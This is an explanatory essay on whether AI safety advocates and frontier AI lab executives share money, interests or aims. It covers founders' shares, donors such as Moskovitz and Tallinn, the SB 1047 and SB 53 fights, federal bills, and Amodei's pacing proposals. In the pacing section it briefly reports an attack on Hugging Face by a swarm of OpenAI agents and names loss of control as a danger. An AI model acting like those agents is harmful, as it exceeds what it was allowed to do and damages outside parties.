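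Alexander would most like governments and companies to agree on a pause. Failing that, he would like the most safety-minded companies to agree on one among themselves. If nobody agrees to anything, he would want those companies to keep their lead, use it to make their AI as safe as they can, and release that AI just before less careful rivals overtake them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to this fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argued that it amounted to the same plan as the one in a much cruder post by an American technology entrepreneur: powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we should hurry to build it first.

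Buterin has a point. Alexander, who wrote an essay arguing against the idea of a corporate plot, would settle for something close to what Anthropic says it is doing now. His position shows that a person can fear AI, run no AI company, and still want some of the companies to keep going, though it doesn't show that he warns about AI for Anthropic's benefit.

Other people worried about AI disagreed with him. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue, though he considers the practical differences between the two sides smaller than they first appear. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a compromise in which one lab stops its frontier training, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if the other labs don't follow.

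Alexander replied to Buterin that he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender just because war is evil. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens responds by arming itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then bring back democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too, and clearly prefers arrest.

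*Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls it counterproductive to sort people into those who want their own side to build superintelligence first and those who want nobody to race. The essay's starting point is international coordination to stop the race, which is also Alexander's first choice. He and his critics mainly disagree about what to do if that fails. It is therefore too broad to say that "safety advocates" want the labs to stop, though pause activists do.

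### Does everyone come from the same subculture?

Karpf also objects to treating advocates as independent witnesses because, he writes, "practically the entire AI safety community" belongs to the Rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and tries to teach people to reason better. He jokes that Rationalism is to Silicon Valley what Scientology is to Hollywood. Rationalists find their careers, fortunes and romantic partners in the same circle, and he thinks they have all convinced themselves of the same extreme beliefs.

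Greenwood (2026) makes fun of the same people in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. Greenwood imagines a country that ignores its aviation safety experts and instead funds new graduates and drone bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs could grow thumbs and fly drones into people.

Karpf is right that people in one circle don't provide independent evidence. A hundred people who all learned to worry on LessWrong are weaker evidence than a hundred who reached the same view separately. But the circle's influence can't explain why Hinton and Bengio are worried. They correspond to the aeronautical engineers in Greenwood's satire, since they came to the subject through decades of academic research on neural networks.

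Karpf also infers too much about what Rationalists want. He says they think they are cleverer than everyone else, and so don't believe government should regulate AI, or at most want it to enforce what wise industry leaders have agreed. That might describe some people at the labs, but not Yudkowsky, the most famous Rationalist, who wants governments to shut down the labs' work by treaty.

A shared culture could still affect what people are willing to say. Someone whose friends and former housemates work at Anthropic may find it awkward to call the company reckless, which would help explain why the criticism came so late. But such ties would tend to make advocates gentler with the labs, and wouldn't give them a reason to exaggerate the danger.

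### Shared beliefs and shared interests

People with the same beliefs about AI may also buy the same shares. Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares or getting a job at Anthropic that pays partly in stock. They agree with the most enthusiastic optimists that AI will be incredibly powerful. They also think it might kill everyone, but for an investor the first belief matters more.

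An advocate who took this advice would have a stake in AI's success, so campaigning for a ban on training would put their own savings at risk. Such an investment is therefore a poor explanation for loud warnings. It might explain why someone keeps quiet, or asks for audits instead of a ban.

Yudkowsky and Anthropic's founders share a lot of history and some beliefs, but their interests are sharply opposed. The treaty Yudkowsky wants would stop Anthropic from training its next model and could cost its shareholders a fortune. He expects everyone to die if Anthropic builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

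People can also want the same thing without sharing a belief. Karpf thinks superintelligence is imaginary, and worries that the rush to build it will make everything else worse. He doubts that the Trump administration could regulate AI sensibly, so he wants to slow the industry down through local fights over data centres. He and a PauseAI volunteer could easily both oppose a new data centre at a public meeting.

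## Money, jobs and shares

Of the three claims that tie advocates to executives, shared backing is the easiest to check, because publicly traded companies have to disclose their main owners and many charities publish their grants. The claim is partly true, since some of the biggest donors to AI safety groups were also among Anthropic's first investors. But those donors would lose money if the campaigners they fund succeeded in stopping the labs.

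### What the executives own

Amodei's stake is the best documented. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated from the ownership table in Anthropic's filing that each of the seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, roughly 1.4% of the company. Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83 and about $23 billion by the end of the first day of trading.

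The co-founders have sold very few of their shares. When Anthropic (2026) set the price of its offering, existing holders were selling only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares offered. Even if the co-founders had sold all 23.6 million, that would be about 1.4% of what they own. Almost all of their wealth still depends on the share price.

Outside shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic's founders to do anything. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the co-founders together control 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. So if Anthropic races, it will be mostly because its founders decided to, though they may feel they have little choice.

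*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, and it can pay the rest only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep giving it money. Commitments this long also count against Doctorow's theory of a government rescue.

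Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's core business plan is to get AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei told CNBC that a company able to drive at 200 miles an hour, up from 60, might choose to drive at 90. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports the remark and gives the company's market value as $1.75 trillion. Driving at 90 is still 50% faster than driving at 60, so an investor could accept Amodei's version of slowing down.

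The co-founders have also said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the offer price, Amodei would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. Lichtenberg found that Amodei had already put 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million, into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity. The pledge weakens the idea that he wants the money for himself, but he still has an interest in the share price because a fall would leave him less to give away.

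Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the company's 2025 restructuring didn't give him any. This undercuts the criticism that he talks about extinction to push up the value of his OpenAI shares. He does have other investments that OpenAI can affect. For example, he was a large shareholder in Reddit when OpenAI signed a deal in 2024 to use its content.

OpenAI needs investors, who valued it at roughly $850 billion after a $122 billion financing round (Richmond, 2026, *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation*). The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but hadn't decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

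Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and now works for Alphabet. Alphabet makes most of its money from advertising, so a slowdown in AI development would hurt it less than it would hurt Anthropic. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic (14% in early 2025, according to court filings), so it both competes with Amodei's company and profits from it.

### What Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

People who defend the sincerity of former lab employees often point to the money those employees gave up. These stories are good evidence, but people tend to exaggerate them.

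Kokotajlo risked losing the $2 million in shares that Alexander mentions, but he apparently kept them. When he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024, he believed the company could cancel the shares, which he has said made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public that May, OpenAI said it wouldn't cancel anyone's vested shares (those an employee has already earned). He couldn't have known that when he refused, so refusing was still brave.

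Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he left Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left after four months and that employees must stay for six before any shares vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Mills doesn't report how much the shares were worth. Alexander's estimate that Coxon "likely" gave up millions is plausible for a researcher who joined a few months before a record share sale, but it is a guess. The amount also depends on how long he would have stayed, since a first vesting date usually releases only part of a grant.

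Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, rightly thinks that Coxon, by leaving his Anthropic shares behind, avoids the charge of getting rich from the company's listing while telling others not to. But Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before.

Coxon isn't an independent advocate in the strict sense, because he owns a small stake in OpenAI, a frontier lab. Kokotajlo may not be one either, if he has kept his shares. But Coxon's stake weakens the motive-based critique, because he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and a temporary ban on improving models would presumably lower the value of his shares.

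Most people who leave a lab over safety haven't made Coxon's sacrifice. Mills points out that other researchers resigned after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. A rich person can still resign on principle, but it costs them less.

### Who pays the campaigners?

The best-known campaign groups have quite different donors. MIRI has relied on gifts from a few wealthy people for most of its existence. Thiel was an early donor and Tallinn a long-standing one. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended $7.7 million in grants to MIRI over two years.

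The Future of Life Institute got most of its money from a single donation in 2021, when Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Buterin's fortune comes from Ethereum, so the donation did not depend on the success of any AI lab. Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015, eight years before he started xAI.

The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. It also received $6.5 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX in the months before the exchange collapsed. PauseAI is far smaller and depends heavily on unpaid volunteers and donations from individuals.

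Even Bengio now has some of the same backers. LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025 to build safer AI, started with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. But he signed the pause letter in 2023, before LawZero existed.

Campaigners can have selfish reasons to sound alarmed besides needing donors to stay worried. Some have books to sell, for example, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller. If a hardback costs $30 and the authors get 10–15% of that, 100,000 sales bring them $300,000 to $450,000 to share. That's a lot of money for most people, though a good researcher could make more in a year at one of the labs.

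Attention probably matters more than royalties. Someone who makes a frightening prediction is much more likely to get onto television than someone who says AI might be fine. Standing among friends matters too. Someone who has spent fifteen years among friends who all expect disaster would find it painful to say they had changed their mind. I think these pressures could easily make someone exaggerate.

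They don't push anyone towards helping Anthropic or OpenAI, though, which is what the claim of shared backing needs.

A campaigner can also acquire a commercial interest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. His centre was then supporting a California bill that would have required safety testing, and critics saw a conflict of interest. Their point was fair, and they were right to tie it to a specific person, company and bill. Hendrycks gave up his shares in July 2024. He had also become safety adviser to Musk's xAI, for a salary of one dollar and no equity.

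### Donors on both sides

Moskovitz is the strongest case for shared backing. He co-founded Facebook, helped get Anthropic started and sat in on its board meetings without a vote. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a *New York Times* report that his early investment was expected to be worth billions. He has also paid for much of the AI safety movement. Coefficient Giving (2025), called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, working closely with Good Ventures, the foundation Moskovitz and Tuna set up.

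Bass (2026) used these facts to make the most elaborate version of the charge, in a long post on X. He wrote that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now made up most of its portfolio. He argued that Good Ventures pays for METR, which tests Anthropic's models, and for groups such as the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. In his account, gains on the shares fund more articles that frighten readers, the articles create demand for evaluators, and everyone in the network needs Anthropic to survive. He concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll."

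Nobody has confirmed Bass's figures, but the growth he describes is believable. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at nearly $1 trillion in spring 2026, about 16 times as much. If most of a foundation's wealth is in one company's shares, the groups it supports have a reason to hope the company does well. That is a serious problem for an evaluator, and METR ought to expect questions about it.

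The rest of his argument is much weaker. Anthropic has no power to stop a grant from a foundation that owns its shares, so the grant isn't equivalent to a salary from Anthropic. METR also has other donors, and received $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a pool of philanthropists organised by TED. The dates don't fit his argument well either, because most of the $4 billion went out before the Anthropic shares were worth much. Far more of the movement's funding must therefore have come from Facebook money than from Anthropic money.

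Bass's argument also depends on the claim that frightening articles raise Anthropic's share price, which nobody has shown. A dependent group could protect its funding more safely by saying reassuring things about Anthropic. But Moskovitz himself, according to the *Times* report, has repeatedly posted that Anthropic, and AI in general, is moving too fast for society to control.

Tallinn also has ties to both sides. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Elevator Problem*, calls him an early Anthropic investor, and he led the company's first big funding round in 2021. His investment is weak evidence of loyalty to Anthropic, since the Future of Life Institute, which he helped to start, wants to stop the work that makes his shares valuable.

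A third donor, FTX, no longer matters. It invested $500 million in Anthropic, but its bankruptcy managers sold shares for $884 million in 2024 to repay customers, according to Fortune (2025).

#### People who change jobs

Staff connect the two groups even more closely than donors do. Karnofsky, who complained about MIRI's strategy alongside Amodei in 2013, later co-founded Open Philanthropy. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million, and he joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. They later married, she became Anthropic's president, and by early 2025 he was also working at Anthropic.

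Critics are right that AI safety funders and AI companies are closely connected. One man has helped run a major funder of AI safety, sat on the board of one frontier lab and taken a job at another. Readers could reasonably give less weight to what he says about either company.

Others have gone into government. Christiano, who founded the nonprofit that METR grew out of, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. People who oppose regulation have made similar moves. Sacks went from his investment firm to the White House, and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, went there as an adviser on AI.

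People who expect to move between these jobs have a reason not to make enemies. That could lead an evaluator to write a milder report or a civil servant to ask easier questions. Yudkowsky has less reason to hold back, since he presumably doesn't want a job at Anthropic.

#### Money that hasn't arrived yet

The claim of shared backing could become much truer over the next few years. If the seven co-founders give away 80% of their shares, their gifts would be worth about $112 billion at the offer price, 28 times what Coefficient Giving directed in its first eleven years. Employees also have shares to give, and Anthropic has matched some of their donations. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes "enormous riches about to hit nonprofits" and the cost to the company's other owners.

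Much of the new money may go through existing funders. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, to a fund it wholly owns. The company will add up to 2% more each time its value rises by half. It ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, but said it might make large donations to nonprofits. Any safety group that took this money would have a much closer financial tie to Anthropic than METR has through Good Ventures.

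Donors on this scale could change the movement without changing anyone's opinions. Anthropic's staff will probably give to groups they find sensible, such as those that do technical research or test models. Few will want to fund PauseAI, because its success could put them out of work. In ten years, the groups on good terms with the labs could have hundreds of employees each, while those that want to shut the labs down still rely on volunteers. An observer might then mistakenly conclude that the movement had become more moderate because people had been persuaded.

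So far, getting rich hasn't brought the two groups together. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

### The critics have money in AI too

The critics often have larger financial stakes than the campaigners they accuse. Huang owns roughly 3.5% of Nvidia, whose customers would need fewer of its chips if governments stopped the training of bigger models. Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If sharing an investor makes two groups one camp, then Nvidia belongs in that camp with Tallinn and Moskovitz, although Huang says he has never worried about AI.

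Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI as well as in the startups that licensing would burden, and he sits on Meta's board. If licensing did protect the biggest labs, as he fears, his gains on large companies would offset some of his losses on small ones. He still stands to lose from a general slowdown.

LeCun's financial interest is harder to work out. His company, AMI Labs, works on "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves, because he thinks language models are a dead end. A law that licensed all advanced AI would cost AMI money, but one that stopped only the training of giant language models might help it by pushing investors and researchers towards other approaches. LeCun opposed such rules long before he founded AMI, but he was then working for Meta, which had its own reasons to oppose them.

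Goertzel, who accused Coxon of following an effective altruist playbook, runs SingularityNET, a project to build decentralised AI. Bender has no AI company, but she and Hanna published a book, *The AI Con*, in 2025, so she has the same interest in sales and attention as Yudkowsky and Soares. Having a book out is not a good reason to dismiss her arguments.

### Who gains if AI slows down?

| | Money or career at stake | If AI development slows |
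|---|---|---|
| **Lab executives** | Billions in shares for Amodei; control of a company for Altman | Lose badly if only their own company slows; might gain if every rival has to slow too |
| **Former staff with lab shares** | Coxon's OpenAI shares, of unknown value | Their shares probably fall, but people take them more seriously |
| **Donors with lab shares** | Billions for Moskovitz; an undisclosed stake for Tallinn | Lose money and have less to give away |
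| **Paid campaigners** | Salaries, grants, book sales and reputation | Get what they asked for, but may lose funding if donors relax or their shares fall |
| **Volunteers** | Their own time | Get what they asked for and no money |
| **Critics with AI investments** | Nvidia shares for Huang; a portfolio for Andreessen; AMI Labs for LeCun | Huang and Andreessen lose; LeCun may gain or lose, depending on the rules |
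| **Critics without them** | Salaries, book sales and reputation | Little changes financially |

The amounts in these rows differ greatly. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price, which can happen on an ordinary day, costs Amodei about $200 million. That would fund MIRI for around 25 years at $8 million a year.

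## What executives and advocates ask governments and companies to do

If the claim of shared effect is right and campaigners' warnings mostly help the leading labs, the labs should usually welcome the laws that campaigners write. In the first big test, in California in 2024, most of the labs tried to stop such a law.

California's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. The state's attorney general could have sued if a model caused mass deaths or $500 million of damage. Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety were among the bill's sponsors, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from Congress, though Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency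 15 months earlier. Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee, William Saunders, wrote that Altman had often called for regulation but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

Anthropic first said it would support California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, only if lawmakers changed it. It mainly wanted the state to punish companies after a disaster and mostly leave their precautions alone beforehand. Lawmakers made many of the changes. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

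This episode gives some support to Carney's view that companies write their own rules, since a lab softened a bill that campaigners had helped to draft. It fits much less well with the claim that the two groups' efforts have the same effect. Even if OpenAI opposed a law that would help it because it expected a better federal one, over which it could reasonably hope for more influence, the campaigners were still getting in its way.

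They came back in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. This weaker law requires developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the argument about fixed compliance costs barely applies. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it anyway, while Anthropic endorsed it. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that Anthropic had also helped to pass transparency laws in New York and Illinois. He referred to "many safety advocates (including Anthropic)", so at least one lab executive puts his company in the campaigners' camp.

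In a statement in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not, although all three had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction. Unlike that sentence, the new statement included a call to ban something their companies were trying to build.

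| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Superintelligence statement (2025) | Anthropic's leaked bill (October 2026) | Federal proposals (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Opposed | Lobbied against it | Altman didn't sign | No known position | Wants outside testing and limits on superintelligence, but would keep building |
| **Anthropic** | Asked for changes, then mildly favourable | Endorsed | Amodei didn't sign | Wrote it | Wants testing, government power to block models, and waiting periods |
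| **Google DeepMind** | Google opposed | No known endorsement | Hassabis didn't sign | No known position | Hassabis favours outside testing before release |
| **Meta** | Opposed | Lobbied against it | Zuckerberg didn't sign | No known position | Has agreed to voluntary outside audits |
| **Pause activists** | PauseAI backed it as a first step | Falls far short of a halt | Support its demand | Falls far short of a halt | Want a halt, as in the Casar–Sanders bill |
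| **Moderate safety groups** | Co-sponsored | Co-sponsored | No common position | Critics called it too weak | Want binding rules that leave stronger state laws alone |

Anthropic falls on the same side as Encode on SB 53 but on the same side as Meta on the superintelligence statement.

### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies,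 make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much more drastic measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place.

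In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

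This draft asked for less than Amodei had in public. In June, he had compared frontier models to airliners and asked for something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe plane. Outside testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could then block any model that posed "unacceptable risks", which sounds like a lower bar than the draft's bar of imminent catastrophe.

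Six weeks after the leak, Amodei went further, calling for the government to be able to block a dangerous model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its release. He also wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum requirements, so that states could pass stricter ones. The campaigners' criticism may have changed his mind, but a company risks little by asking for tough rules in an essay. The next draft Anthropic's lobbyists hand to a congressional office will be better evidence of what the company is willing to accept.

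### Pacing, pausing and banning

Amodei proposed slowing down in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He thought it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, since similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

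His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order:

1. Every frontier lab lets outside evaluators work inside the company, where they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides are keeping it.

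In September Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down. If the labs later agree on a limit, the evaluators are meant to let each lab trust that the others are obeying it.

A pause would temporarily stop the training of more capable models. A ban would forbid some kind of AI altogether, or until its developers meet a condition such as scientific consensus that it is safe. With pacing, the labs keep training. Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He also promises that developers could have this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Pause activists would gladly sacrifice the companies' commercial advantage, and many readers who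 suspect a cartel will see his promise to protect it as evidence.

In the November essay, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab couldn't use a significantly better model to improve future models. A lab that finished such a model on 1 March would have to wait until at least 30 April before letting it work on its successor. The lab could still sell the model to customers in the meantime. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version on its own.

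People who want AI development to stop were unimpressed by two weeks. After the September essay, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, when "You need to stop the car!" In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 because it had been too generous. He supposes that AI might need another six generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, but even then six waits of 14 days add up to only 12 weeks.

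In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much the waiting periods would slow AI progress, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if the lab kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are median estimates with a lot of uncertainty, and the model could be wrong about how AI will speed up its own development. The estimates also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every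 small improvement, which is generous to Amodei's proposal.

If the estimates are roughly right, Amodei's suggested waiting period would gain less than half a year, well short of the year or two he thinks would make a big difference. He wants a government agency to be able to lengthen the period substantially, so the time gained might eventually reach that level.

Lifland and his colleagues support more of the plan than Häggström's reaction might suggest. They back mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block models. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, which they think requires many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think a domestic slowdown can't be enough. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that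 America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project also want different kinds of limits. Amodei would stop a model that reaches a certain level of capability before its safety measures have caught up, so someone must judge whether those measures are good enough. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power a company may use for AI research. A cap is crude, but inspectors could probably count chips more reliably than they could judge whether a new model is safe.

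### Subpoenas, hunger strikes and campaign money

The two groups have also fought each other directly. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Johnston's Midas Project, as part of its legal battle with Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy served him papers at home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, which it was lobbying against.

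OpenAI said that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that it wanted to know who was paying for this. Encode and the Midas Project both said that Musk wasn't funding them. The Future of Life Institute had taken his money, but that was ten years earlier. OpenAI was in effect making its own claim of shared backing, that the campaigners were a front for a rival lab's owner. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

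Activists have taken their demands directly to the labs' offices. In June 2025, about 60 PauseAI supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking a promise about safety reporting when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Members of Stop AI, a more confrontational group, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office, and police arrested several of them. That September, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, the lab that talks most about safety, and demanded that it stop racing. Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside DeepMind but asked only that Hassabis promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading labs stopped too.

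It's hard to explain why a company would demand advocates' private messages if those advocates were helping to advertise its product. Their protests are easier to explain that way, because people can stage a protest for show, and a sufficiently suspicious critic could say that hunger strikers are good publicity for a company that sells a fearsome product.

Anthropic and some safety advocates do support the same side in elections. Leading the Future, which Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund, supports candidates who want light regulation. Innovation Council Action, whose directors include the two executives from Sacks's firm, backs Trump's approach to AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter rules. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written the New York law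 that Anthropic says it helped to pass. A group affiliated with Public First Action spent about $450,000 supporting him.

Public First Action campaigns for AI safety with money from Anthropic, a frontier lab, and anyone reading its advertisements should know that. A critic could fairly call this a case of shared backing. But the president of another frontier lab was paying to defeat the kind of candidate Anthropic was paying to elect, so the labs don't share a single interest in these races. Anthropic's money also doesn't go to people who want to stop Anthropic. Mowshowitz recounts that Calvin, whose group had worked with the company on SB 53, was arguing with Amodei in public by the following October.

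### Should one lab stop alone?

People who fear AI for similar reasons can still disagree about what a worried company should do. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) says his first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that he hopes would last for decades. In his fallback, Plan C, safety-minded companies stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead to make it safe. Their lead over careless rivals determines how long they have for this work, whether one company is six months ahead or two companies share a two-month lead.

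The companies would wait until the last moment so that they could study almost superintelligent AI, which should teach them more than today's models can. Alexander admits that the plan is dangerous and has many details to get right.

Alexander says most of the AI safety community expected something like Plan C until about 2023. After the release of ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, a global pause looked more achievable, and he thinks people were right to put more effort into it. He now thinks they have gone too far. Newcomers either haven't heard of Plan C or take it for "some kind of accelerationist plot" to distract them from Plan A. He worries most about safety-minded companies stopping alone and safety-minded employees quitting, because if the race continues without them, the companies in front will be the ones that care least about safety. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the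 essay, Alexander thinks this strategy even makes a global pause less likely.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, replied three days later that Alexander was attacking a weak version of the idea. Irving defends a temporary pause in which one lab stops training under terms that suit its own teams, which is much easier than writing a definition that fits every company. The lab adapts those terms over time so that other companies and governments can join, and it resumes training if they don't.

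A lab that stopped on these terms would lose some of its lead but wouldn't leave the race to careless rivals for good. So Alexander's worry applies mainly to a lab that never restarts or whose best researchers leave during the pause.

Alexander can answer that a lab should promise to stop if the others do, since it gives up nothing until they agree. Irving doesn't think such a promise is necessarily easier to get. To keep it, a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped. Suppose a rival cancels its largest training run but continues with hundreds of small experiments. A company that wanted to carry on could easily decide that this didn't count as stopping. Irving thinks companies rarely act on that kind of evidence but do know how to stop their own training.

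Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance lies in doing well without one. He still expects that reasonable calls for labs to stop will do more good than harm, even without a pause. *Contra Scott on SURA* raises a moral objection that doesn't depend on the odds. Buterin reminds Alexander that he used to recommend methods that work better for good people than for bad ones, such as honest debate. Racing ahead because you trust yourself isn't such a method, because it works just as well for anyone else who trusts themselves, as everyone in AI seems to.

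Amodei's reason for not stopping is different from Plan C. He argues that a successful and careful company makes the others more careful, in what he calls a "race to the top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate" and so doesn't justify the extra speed.

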